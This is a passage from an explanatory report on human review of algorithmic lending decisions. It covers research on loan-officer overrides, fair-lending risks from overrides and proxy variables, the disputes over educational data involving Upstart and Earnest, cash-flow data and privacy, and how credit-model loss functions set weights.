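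A model can also go wrong for thousands of people at once. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied US car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Some lenders automate many more applications above certain credit scores, so Khoei compared loans just above those scores with loans just below them. Before the pandemic, defaults did not differ significantly between automated and human decisions. After it began, automated loans defaulted more often. Khoei found that human underwriters, the employees who assess applications, made smaller, shorter loans, and argues that they also gave less weight to credit scores inflated by payment holidays. Interest rates on the automated loans also rose, which may explain some of the extra defaults.

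The models in Khoei's study approved loans that were too large or too risky, so a right to have refusals reviewed would not have caught the problem. An analyst monitoring the whole system might have caught it, and could then have lowered the cut-off or the maximum loan size.

### What reviewers need to see

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment with people who evaluated loans using an algorithm's recommendations, and varied whether they could see the main factors behind each recommendation. According to Lu in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the algorithm was already very accurate, and the benefit of human involvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected specific mistakes. Evaluators were best at correcting mistakes when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. An explanation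 might count a steady job in an applicant's favour and frequent job changes against the same applicant.

Showing evaluators the reasons made their overrides more selective and more accurate, though not much more frequent. Lu told Arizona State University that the evaluators reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

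An explanation may not be enough by itself. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports an experiment with a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they received explanations. Evaluators with both extensive information and explanations achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone, but those with only one of the two did not improve on the machine's rate. Colorado's requirement that a reviewer consider the primary evidence and understand the principal factors is broadly in line with this result. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the two findings are not fully independent.

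Reviewers can also contribute private knowledge. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 firms that give trade credit, letting business customers pay later. All received credit scores and recommended credit limits from a neural network, and a randomly chosen half also got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. Departures from the model's recommendations increased by 18% more among firms with the slider than among the others.

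Customers of firms with the slider later paid more reliably and had better credit scores. The improvement came entirely from very opaque customers, private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no difference for other private companies or for public ones. When several suppliers competed for a customer, firms with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders, which may have been their aim.

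These results apply only partly to consumer credit. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years and know that a large order is coming. A bank employee who reads a stranger's application for $10,000 has no such knowledge unless the applicant provides it. The nearest equivalent to an opaque company is a person with little credit history, and a reviewer could help that person by asking for rent receipts or an explanation of a gap in employment. The result for companies with social media accounts also suggests that a reviewer's advantage shrinks as models use more sources of data. Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short and may not apply to other kinds of lending.

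More recent work on business loans has produced similar findings. The presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a lender in Zhejiang, China, where loan officers decided alone until 2020 and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made decisions based on the model's recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, meaning facts that do not fit easily into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. Similarly, in medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw AI predictions, but did when they received more information about the context.

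Evidence from LendingClub, a US lending platform, suggests that a reviewer can sometimes find risks that an algorithm missed, even without new information. The platform randomly selected some borrowers for verification by a person. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared them with other borrowers who had identical credit profiles, using applications from 2007 to 2020. The borrowers checked by a person paid significantly higher interest rates, and the increases predicted defaults that the algorithm's own rates had not. Woo and colleagues conclude that people process the same information differently, though they think some increases reflected excessive caution. The checks could also have revealed facts missing from the profiles. A refused applicant needs a reviewer with a different skill, the ability to find creditworthiness that the algorithm missed.

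### When reviewers make decisions worse

The largest recent experiment on human oversight of lending produced discouraging results. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Of these, 705 worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, while the rest worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

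The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants in the lending game. Each received a loan of 100 points, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They could return any amount from 0 to 300, and on average they returned 108. The researchers used the results to train two models. The "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

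Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third of the bankers got advice from the generic model, a third got advice from the fair model and the rest got none. The researchers paid the bankers according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid. The table shows the average repayment in points.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
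| Applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The bankers without AI did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Those with AI did no better, although they would have gained 8 to 10 points per loan by following every recommendation. Across both professions, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

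The experiment probably overstates the advantage of following a model. Gaudeul and colleagues trained their models on the same 528 people whom the models later graded. The game also measured generosity more than ability to repay, since every applicant had the money. The bankers saw only the information that the models had used, so they had no payslip or letter that might have given them a good reason to disagree. The result is a reason for caution about reviewers who have no independent information, but it is weaker evidence about those who do.

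*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the participants as showing algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Laws on human oversight often focus on the opposite problem, automation bias. In interviews, participants said they were better than an AI at judging individual cases. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

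Bank staff may defer to a model more at work than participants did in the experiment, as they seem to have done with low scores in the SCHUFA case. A loan officer who overrides the model may have to answer for a default, whereas a participant risked a few euros. Züger and colleagues suggest that officers who fear serious consequences for mistakes may be less willing to go against a recommendation.

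A good model also gives people less reason to pay attention. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, presents a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. The same could happen in lending. If two in every 100 refusals contain a correctable error and each review takes 45 minutes, a reviewer would have to work carefully for 75 hours to find both, and most would be tempted to skim.

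People also make mistakes unrelated to how they treat a model's advice. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human underwriters with an algorithm at a large US car lender. According to an earlier version of the paper, the lender had randomly assigned the 140,000 applications in the sample to one or the other. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on riskier and more complex ones.

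This result is a problem for lenders that automate the easy applications and send the hard ones to staff. But the experiment does not show whether those staff would improve on a model's recommendation, because the people in it replaced the algorithm rather than checking it. It also covers a period of economic stability. Khoei found that during the pandemic, fully automated lenders did worse than lenders that also used human underwriters, especially with borrowers who had low incomes or low credit scores. Risky borrowers may therefore be the group for whom human judgment is most useful when conditions change suddenly and least useful in ordinary times.

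### The fair-lending objection

Overrides can also bring back discrimination that a lender has tried to remove. A model with a fixed cut-off applies the same rule to everyone, but an officer who can make exceptions may make them more readily for some people than others. If the model refuses 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar records, and officers override 10% of the men's refusals but 5% of the women's, 100 men and 50 women get loans. A lender that tested only the model for discrimination would miss this difference.

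Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' personal preferences affected their choices whether or not they had an AI. In the combined results for hiring and lending, participants without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the bias against Italians. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices against women and Italians. Participants often ignored good recommendations but still adopted some of the model's bias. The pattern differed by profession, as bankers without an AI did not discriminate by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income.

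The researchers also tested whether accurate, unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. For example, a lender might choose a man over a woman unless she seems at least two points better. If her true score is 7 and his is 6, a lender who knows the scores would choose him, but one who has to guess might put her at 8 and him at 5, and choose her. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, since personal preferences had about the same influence with an AI as without one.

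Lenders sometimes have staff review a decision only when the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines what could happen when such cases are marked with a yellow flag. An officer may approve an applicant whom the model wrongly scored as too risky because it had little data on similar people. But an officer may also refuse someone the model would have approved, and if officers do this more often to members of a protected group, that group is worse off than with no review. The paper concludes that lenders should not expect overrides to help under-represented groups by default.

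Some reviewers do reduce bias. Lu and Zhang report that evaluators in the microloan experiment who had both extensive information and explanations showed less gender bias. The objection therefore supports controlling overrides more than banning them. A bank could require officers to justify every override with a documented fact, such as a corrected credit report, rather than a hunch, and then compare how often they override refusals for different groups. One researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that turns down loans when an employee has a bad feeling, even if everything else looks good. In the United States, that practice would be hard to defend if the bad feelings were mostly about applicants from one ethnic group.

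### What an override has to earn

Even an unbiased reviewer can lose money for the lender, because one default costs much more than one repaid loan earns. Take a loan slightly smaller than the Colorado one, on which the bank earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. If p is the share of overridden applicants who repay, the bank breaks even when:

p × $800 = (1 − p) × $6,000, so p = 6,000 / 6,800 ≈ 0.882.

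Each default cancels the earnings from seven and a half good loans, so overriding refusals is profitable only if at least 88% of the applicants repay. If a reviewer overrode refusals at random among applicants with a 14% risk of default, the bank would lose an average of $152 per loan, because only 86% would repay.

To improve on the model's decisions, a reviewer has to find refused applicants who are more likely to repay than the rest. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 refusals, 100 rest on a correctable error. Those 100 applicants would repay 92% of the time, and the other 900 would repay 80% of the time. If the reviewer overrides 100 refusals and 75 of them were errors, the approved group repays 89% of the time and the bank earns $5,200. If only 60 were errors, the repayment rate drops to 87.2% and the bank loses $7,040, even though most of the overrides were correct.

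The bank also has to pay for reviews. At $30 each, reviewing all 1,000 files would cost $30,000, more than the $25,600 the bank would earn if the reviewer corrected all 100 errors and made no mistakes. Reviewing only promising cases can be profitable. If 150 applicants ask for a review and 60 of them have a correctable error, the reviews cost $4,500 and a perfect reviewer earns the bank $15,360, so the bank can still profit if the reviewer makes some mistakes. Applicants can help select the right cases because they often know that a late payment never happened.

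Actual costs may be higher. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, a blog post by the automation software vendor dotData, puts the cost of underwriting a car loan application at $40 to $70 and says most underwriters handle 80 to 120 a month. At those rates, underwriting 10,000 refused applications each month would require about 100 underwriters and cost $400,000 to $700,000 a month. dotData has an interest in making human work look expensive, but staffing is a real constraint. Khoei found that lenders with both human and automated underwriting sent only modestly more applications to people during the pandemic, and attributed this to staff being overstretched and more being hard to hire.

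These sums include only the lender's money. An applicant who gets a loan instead of turning to a much more expensive lender may gain far more than the review costs. But a borrower who defaults may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, so a wrong override can hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

A bank can only partly check whether its reviewers meet the 88% standard, because it learns whether applicants repay only when it lends to them. It sees the outcome when a reviewer overrides a refusal, but not when a reviewer confirms one or refuses someone the model would have approved. Wrongful refusals, which a right to review is meant to correct, are therefore the hardest errors for a lender to count.

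Repayment rates are a misleading measure of an officer's skill at overriding refusals. Suppose one officer overrides 20 refusals in a year and 19 of the borrowers repay, while another overrides 200 and 180 repay. The first officer has the higher repayment rate, 95% compared with 90%, but earned the bank $9,200, while the second earned it $24,000. Neither rate shows how many good applicants the officer left refused.

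Comparing overrides with ordinary approvals is no better, because reviewers choose from applicants the model scored as too risky. The borrowers they approve will probably default more often than those the model approves, even if every override was sensible. It is fairer to compare the default rate on overrides with the break-even rate, but chance has a large effect on small numbers of loans. At the break-even rate, about 24 of 200 borrowers would default, and in a typical year the number could easily be five higher or lower. The bolder officer's 20 defaults might therefore reflect skill or luck. The bank may also have to wait years for the loans to end before it can count the defaults.

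If an officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer's name is on the file, but nobody finds out when an officer wrongly confirms a refusal. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore confirm too many refusals, and will receive no feedback that might correct the habit.

A lender could learn more by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If their average risk of default were 20%, each loan would lose $560 on average, so a sample of 500 would cost $280,000. The experiment would also put about 100 people into default. Alternatively, the lender could check credit reports later to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But those loans may have had different terms, and applicants whom every lender refused would have no such loans to check.

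Any claim that human reviewers reduce wrongful refusals, including Lu's, depends on some way of finding out how refused applicants would have behaved. Laboratory studies can use past cases whose outcomes are known. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants played loan officers with records of past loans. They lost up to 10 cents either for approving a borrower who had defaulted or for refusing one who had repaid. Real loan officers rarely learn that a refusal was wrong, and a default costs far more than a missed loan. Jansen and colleagues assigned applications at random to make their groups comparable, but they could observe defaults only on loans that the lender made.

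### The claim to be heard

Some arguments for human review do not depend on accuracy. A credit model scores the Colorado applicant by how people with similar records have behaved. The applicant may want to reply that the record is wrong, that the late payment happened during a hospital stay, or that a bank should not hold one late payment against anybody. To contest the decision, the applicant needs someone who can understand the reply, can change the decision, and will give reasons if it stands. On this view, the bank owes the applicant a hearing even if its reviewers correct no more errors than they introduce, much as a court lets a defendant speak even when the evidence seems overwhelming.

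Züger and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who describe nine roles that people can play in automated systems. These include correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the person affected, justifying the decision and taking responsibility for it. Another is the "stand-in", who is there mainly as proof that something has been done. A bank that hires reviewers only to satisfy the law, and blames them when something goes wrong, does little to protect the applicant's dignity.

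One objection is that a hearing is only a courtesy if it cannot change the result. But if reviewers can change the result, their overrides will bring in all the costs and biases described above. The argument from dignity must therefore still take some account of accuracy. Reviewers would not have to outperform the model, though, as long as they did not make decisions much worse.

A refused applicant could meet the same mistake at every lender and never find anyone able to discuss it. Many lenders use the same credit bureaus, and on a platform like Upstart all the partners share one model. Another partner might have a higher cut-off, but it would start from the same estimate of 14%. Others would say that nobody has a right to a loan and that a refused applicant can try another bank, but that would be a good answer only if lenders judged people independently.

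Software could also handle many objections without a person. If the late payment was false, the applicant could upload proof to a website, which would remove the entry and rerun the model in seconds. For wrong data, this would probably be faster and more consistent than human review. It would not have helped the man with the severance payment, whose data were correct but incomplete, and it would not help someone who thinks the bank should not use a certain kind of data. A reviewer can at least pass that complaint on to the people who chose the data.

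A more troubling objection is that hearings favour people who argue well. A confident applicant with free time and good English may talk an officer into an override, while someone with an equally good case never asks. Banks can reduce this advantage, but not remove it, by telling every refused applicant about the review in plain language and by basing decisions on documents rather than phone calls. If a bank raises its prices to pay for the reviews, other borrowers bear part of the cost.

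Applicants' claim to be heard requires a bank to give them a competent reviewer when they object and to let them add their own evidence. It is not a reason to have an employee approve every refusal in advance, because applicants have nothing to contest yet at that stage.

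## Deciding which data are relevant to credit

An applicant may agree that a record is accurate and still object that the bank should not have used it. Someone reviewing a single refusal cannot settle that complaint, because developers and managers chose the data before the application arrived. Lenders usually defend their choices by saying the data are relevant to credit, but relevance can mean several things.

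### Four meanings of "relevant"

A variable is predictive if it helps a model distinguish borrowers who will default from those who will repay. It bears on repayment if it reflects an applicant's ability or willingness to pay, as income and past payments do. It is lawful if no statute or regulation forbids its use, and acceptable if applicants would think it fair to judge them by it. A variable can have any of these qualities without the others. If women repaid more often than men, for example, sex would be predictive, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) would still forbid lenders from using it.

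Bank-account cash flow comes closest to having all four. The money left in an account at the end of each month bears directly on whether its owner can afford a loan, and studies have found cash flow predictive. But some applicants would not want a lender to see everything they have bought.

Rent resembles a loan instalment, so a record of paying it on time is relevant to whether an applicant will repay a loan, and most tenants would probably be glad to have it count. But if few landlords report rent, the variable will be blank for most applicants and do little to improve a model's predictions.

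The type of phone an applicant uses can help predict default even though the phone itself does not help them repay. Suppose that 12% of applicants with cheap phones default, compared with 8% of those with expensive ones. The difference is probably because phone type reflects wealth. An applicant could also lower their estimated risk by borrowing a friend's phone, and phone type would become less predictive as more people learned to do this.

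Some purchases are more relevant to credit than others. Large weekly payments to a betting site may bear on repayment. Purchases from a halal butcher might predict default in some set of past loans, but a lender that used them would in effect be sorting applicants by religion. Both can appear on the same bank statement, so after a lender chooses to use cash-flow data, someone must still decide which parts of it the model may use.

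The school an applicant attended is the most disputed case. A college's average test score or default rate describes other students, whereas a late payment is something the applicant did.

### How a neutral variable becomes a proxy

Other variables can still reveal race and sex after both are removed from the data. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored Upstart's model from December 2020 to March 2024, describes a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. The firm treats the use of a close proxy as disparate treatment, which ECOA still forbids.

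An invented example shows how a proxy arises. A lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. The default rate was 8% in group A and 16% in group B, perhaps because group B had less family wealth to fall back on, which the records do not show. The developers delete the column for group but keep the one for type of college. "Type X" colleges enrolled 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Within each group, default rates did not vary by type of college.

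The 1,000 borrowers from type X colleges consist of 800 people from group B, of whom 128 defaulted, and 200 from group A, of whom 16 defaulted. The default rate for all 1,000 is therefore 14.4%. Among the other 1,000 borrowers, 32 people from group B and 64 from group A defaulted, a rate of 9.6%. The algorithm learns that attending a type X college predicts default. With a cut-off of 12%, the lender refuses everyone who attended one. That excludes 80% of group B and 20% of group A. A group A applicant from a type X college gets an estimate of 14.4%, although only 8% of group A borrowers default, whichever type of college they attended.

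Two variables can have the same effect together even when neither does alone. Suppose the developers drop the college and keep two facts: whether a borrower lives in the north or south of the city, and whether their main account is at a bank or a credit union. In each group, half the borrowers live in the north and half use a credit union.

| Borrowers | Group A | Group B | Defaults | Default rate |
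|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, credit union | 100 | 400 | 72 | 14.4% |
| North, bank | 400 | 100 | 48 | 9.6% |
| South, credit union | 400 | 100 | 48 | 9.6% |
| South, bank | 100 | 400 | 72 | 14.4% |

Northerners and southerners both default 12% of the time, and so do customers of banks and of credit unions. Neither fact would help a scorecard that gave separate points for each. A decision tree that split applicants by district and then by account could separate the groups as sharply as the college did. A compliance officer who checked the variables one at a time would approve both.

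To test for proxies in Upstart's model for its 2022 report, Relman Colfax first tried to predict borrowers' sex, and whether they were 62 or older, from Upstart's variables. It measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a prediction finds more members of a group and wrongly includes fewer others. Guessing from the size of each group scored 0.649 for sex and 0.062 for age. Using all of Upstart's variables raised the scores to as high as 0.748 and 0.557. The firm considered the improvement for sex too small to matter in practice, though others might dispute that, but the improvement for age was large.

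The firm then identified the variables that best predicted age and trained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those variables. If a variable only revealed age, removing it would make no difference among people in the same age group. The type X college would fail an equivalent test because it predicts nothing within group A or group B. Upstart's variables passed because removing them had a small but statistically significant effect.

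Relman Colfax still recommended limiting the detail in one of these variables, the year of an applicant's most recent degree. Lenders often do this with the length of a credit history. If they cap it at 120 months, the model cannot distinguish an account opened 12 years ago from one opened 40 years ago. The firm also warned that its tests could not detect proxies formed when variables combine inside the model, as the district and the account do in the table.

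### Who chooses the variables

Developers at the lender or its vendor usually propose variables, and legal, compliance and risk staff can object. Suppose a developer at the Colorado platform wants to add the number of overdrafts in the past six months. Under the practices that FinRegLab describes at large banks, someone would check that the law and the contract with the data supplier allow this use, and consider the applicants' privacy. The developer would find out how many applicants have overdraft data and whether the variable nearly duplicates another, then train the model with and without it. If accuracy hardly improved, the variable would probably not be worth the work of checking its quality for as long as the model was in use.

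Staff would also ask whether the relationship between the variable and risk made sense. More overdrafts should mean more risk, and if the model had learned the reverse, someone would need to find out why. Staff would consider whether the bank could explain the variable to a refused applicant, and they would record why they had kept or dropped it.

FinRegLab notes that lenders tend to document the variables they include much better than those they leave out. An examiner can therefore question the use of overdrafts but may never learn that a developer rejected rent payments without a good reason. Developers can also have a poor understanding of familiar variables. A credit file may contain several versions of an applicant's highest card limit, such as one that counts cards on which the applicant is only an authorised user and one that doesn't. Developers may pick one or two without knowing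 what risk each captures.

Banks tend to prefer models with fewer variables, while non-bank lenders are more likely to use thousands. The number of variables affects how much people can check. A committee could discuss 40 variables in a few meetings and, with some help from software, examine all 780 possible pairs. A model with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs, not counting combinations of three, so reviewers have to rely on statistical tests.

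Many lenders also review variables by judgment and remove those that look like proxies or could damage the lender's reputation, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). In a letter published with the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a 2020 review of six companies, the student lender College Ave said it reviewed every variable before use and regularly afterwards, and used only data about the individual applicant. The CFPB wanted reviews of this kind in January 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) describes the agency as sceptical of alternative data with no direct connection to financial behaviour. The CFPB's later change to Regulation B removed much of the federal pressure behind that view.

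### The dispute over educational data

The argument about colleges is older than machine-learning credit models. In 2007 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, investigated student lenders that set terms by school and warned Congress of "educational redlining", a reference to mortgage redlining, in which lenders penalised people for living in certain neighbourhoods. In 2012 the CFPB examined lenders' use of the Cohort Default Rate, the share of a school's borrowers who default on their federal student loans. It found that using the rate could reduce minority borrowers' access to credit and raise their costs. The FDIC took action against Sallie Mae Bank in 2014 for using the rate.

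The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) drew attention to Upstart. The advocacy group requested quotes for hypothetical 24-year-olds in New York who, it said, differed only in the school they had attended. Each earned $50,000 as an analyst and was refinancing $30,000 of student debt. On a five-year loan, a graduate of New York University (NYU) would pay an APR of 16.34%. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would pay 19.23%, and a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would pay 21.29%. The Howard graduate's loan would cost about $3,500 more in total than the NYU graduate's. On a three-year loan, the difference was $583.

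The group also compared two Wells Fargo student loans and found that the one for community colleges cost $1,134 more on $10,000 borrowed. That comparison is weaker because it used the average of each advertised rate range and the loans ran for different periods.

Upstart's co-founder Paul Gu disputed the method in *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending*. He wrote that one person had submitted 26 applications over two and a half months, that the applicant's credit report had changed in that time, and that the group had published the three results that best suited its case. Both accounts may be partly right, because the credit report could have changed while the answers on the forms stayed the same. Upstart could have settled the question by changing only the school in a single file and rerunning the model. When senators asked how school grouping affected similar borrowers, the company replied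 that, with so many variables, no two applicants were ever the same.

In its letter to the senators, Upstart explained how its model used schools. The model sorted more than 2,900 schools into about eight groups by their students' average admission test score, and was not given the schools' names. Among Upstart's applicants, the estimated Black share was 18% in the lowest group and 11% in the highest. The share varied more across credit score bands, from 25% in the lowest to 8% in the highest. Upstart argued that the school was therefore less closely related to race than credit scores, which nearly every lender uses. But a variable weakly correlated with race can still widen a racial gap when a lender uses it alongside a strongly correlated one.

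The two sides were also making different comparisons. The Student Borrower Protection Center compared a Howard graduate with an NYU graduate under the same model. Upstart compared its model with a traditional one, and reported that in 2019 it approved 46% more Black applicants at APRs 25% lower. Both claims can be true, because if a traditional lender would charge a Howard graduate 26%, an offer of 21% is an improvement, even though the graduate still pays more than an otherwise identical NYU graduate who gets 16%.

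Upstart's main fairness test used the traditional model as its standard, which made the test easier to pass. Suppose the traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and the new one approves 60% and 30%. Approvals rise by half in both groups, so the new model would probably pass, although the gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

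There is also disagreement about why a borrower's school predicts default. Upstart said it kept variables only if they reliably improved accuracy. The Student Borrower Protection Center cited research finding that a college's selectivity had little or no effect on later earnings. If that is right, attending a selective college may predict repayment mainly because its students come from richer families, in which case the lender is favoring applicants for their parents' wealth.

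A lender can use educational data without ranking schools. MeasureOne, a data company, told the senators that its credit score used grades, credits earned and type of degree but left out the school and the subject because they could act as proxies. An A therefore counted the same at any college. This approach ties the estimate to the applicant's own work, but it may discard some predictive information, and grades can also reflect a student's circumstances.

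Upstart stopped grouping schools by admission scores before the monitoring began. Relman Colfax took no position on the 2020 study. The firm found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, and it found no price differences above its thresholds. However, the version of the model it tested approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. Removing suspect variables therefore does not guarantee similar outcomes, and the parties later disagreed about whether Upstart should adopt an alternative model.

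### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies and no court has tested.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate. One of the attorney general's allegations was that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. When Earnest launched the product in 2015, the CFPB had already criticised the variable and the FDIC had acted against another lender for using it. The model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, so neither machine learning nor a lack of human involvement explains why it included the Cohort Default Rate.

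Earnest also used a "knockout rule", which refuses an application automatically before any model scores it. Until June 2023, the lender refused every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder (a permanent resident). The attorney general alleged that the rule risked discrimination by national origin, and noted that Earnest applied it without assessing applicants' ability to repay.

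The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required the compliance officer to receive a written certificate that each new criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received one. In 2020 Earnest told the senators that its compliance team monitored lending decisions through "transactional testing", which checks individual applications. According to the attorney general, the company did no such testing of decisions that involved employees' judgment.

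The settlement bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank in any model, from automatically refusing non-citizens without green cards, and from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts. Earnest must set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair, and let employees report to it any concerns about bias without repercussions. It must test its models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. It must keep an inventory of its models and the data behind them, and records of each decision for four years. After an initial review and report, it must report to the attorney general annually for three more years.

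Dropping a school variable may not close the gap in approval rates between applicants from different schools. Earnest told the senators that by 2020 the only educational data its main refinancing model used was the type of degree. From April 2019 to January 2020, Earnest approved 64.2% of applicants from institutions with many minority students and 73.5% of other applicants. The company attributed the difference to income and credit records. The attorney general's claim about the Cohort Default Rate relied partly on disparate impact under ECOA. Because of the change to Regulation B, similar cases now depend more on state law.

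### Whether alternative data widen access

The case for alternative data is strongest for cash-flow data. For *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), FinRegLab built credit models from the anonymised records of a national credit bureau and a data aggregator, a company that gathers bank-account data for lenders and other firms. It then compared the models' predictions with what happened on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. A machine-learning model that used both kinds of data predicted default best, overall and in every subgroup, and approved the most applicants at most levels of risk. The machine-learning model that used only credit-bureau data generally came second.

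FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) reports a smaller gain from cash-flow data than from machine learning. It projects that if 4% more borrowers counted as creditworthy, lenders could open roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages. FinRegLab had too little data to measure the effect on people with little or no credit history, whom cash-flow data are most likely to help.

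An earlier FinRegLab study used more than 400,000 loans from six lenders, including Petal, Oportun and Kabbage. *A Historic US Policy Shift Reflects the Promise of Reglabs*, by the investment firm Flourish Ventures, says that cash-flow variables predicted credit risk across this varied group. Chase and PayPal have since arranged to use cash-flow services from Nova Credit, according to PYMNTS's *Cash Flow Data Lets Banks See Borrowers That FICO Scores Miss*.

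There is much less evidence for educational data, and it comes mainly from Upstart's comparisons with a traditional model. Like Upstart's 2025 simulation, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data. The gains in approvals were also uneven, at 45% for applicants under 62 and 32% for older applicants in 2019.

### Privacy, accuracy and consent

A lender that wants to know whether the Colorado applicant can afford $300 a month needs income, regular bills and perhaps the lowest balance in each month. The full bank statement may also show payments to a cancer clinic, a trade union and a mosque. The lender could ask the data supplier to calculate these figures and send only those. This would protect privacy but make errors harder for a reviewer to find.

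Such errors are likely because software must interpret raw records. If it counts a $2,000 gift from a parent as wages, it will overstate the applicant's income, and if it treats a transfer to the applicant's own savings account as spending, it will understate what the applicant can afford. Educational data have similar problems. Upstart's staff collected some school data by hand from college websites, and MeasureOne had to convert transcripts from different grading schemes to a common scale. Gu's complaint that one tester had invented 26 educational histories also shows that an applicant could get a quote using false information. And when a model uses a college's average test score, a refused applicant may have nothing to correct, because the average can be accurate but a poor guide to that person.

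Lenders often answer privacy objections by pointing to consent. MeasureOne told the senators that it obtained a student's explicit permission for each data transfer and each purpose. But permission means less when an applicant needs the money and every lender asks for the same access.

Even optional sharing can put pressure on people who decline. Take 100 applicants whose credit files all imply a 14% risk of default. If the 60 with the healthiest bank accounts share their data and turn out to have an average risk of 10%, the other 40 must have an average risk of 20%:

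0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

A lender that notices this will treat a refusal to share as a bad sign, even if the applicant only wanted privacy. It could instead promise to score applicants who decline on their credit files alone, at 14%. With a cut-off of 15%, it would then approve all 40 and lose money on them, so a lender under commercial pressure would be unlikely to keep the promise unless a regulator required it.

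## Who sets the weights in a credit model

After a lender chooses its variables, it has to give each one a weight. With a points scorecard, a person can do this by hand, as Earnest's staff did. In a machine-learning model, an algorithm finds the weights. At the Colorado platform, for example, an algorithm determined that a late payment on a card in regular use should add 0.30 to the applicant's total. But people set the problem that the algorithm solves by deciding what counts as a default, which past loans to use, which patterns to rule out, when to stop training and where to put the cut-off. Each of these choices can change who gets a loan.

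### What the algorithm minimises

The algorithm searches for the weights that give the lowest value of a loss function, a formula that measures how far a model's estimates were from what happened. For estimates of default, developers usually choose the logistic loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of past loans, and pᵢ is the model's estimated probability of default for loan i. The label yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid, so only one of the two terms is nonzero for each loan. If the model estimated 14% and the borrower repaid, the loan adds −ln 0.86, or 0.15, to the sum. If the borrower defaulted, it adds −ln 0.14, or 1.97. A default on a loan with an estimate of 1% adds 4.61, so confident mistakes add the most to the sum.

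If 14 of 100 borrowers with identical records defaulted, the average log loss is 0.405 when the model estimates each borrower's chance of default at 14%, 0.464 at 5% and 0.475 at 30%. Minimising the loss therefore moves estimates towards the default rates in the data. Each new tree in a boosted model predicts the errors y − p, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and p is the current estimate. At an estimate of 14%, the error is 0.86 for a borrower who defaulted and −0.14 for one who repaid.

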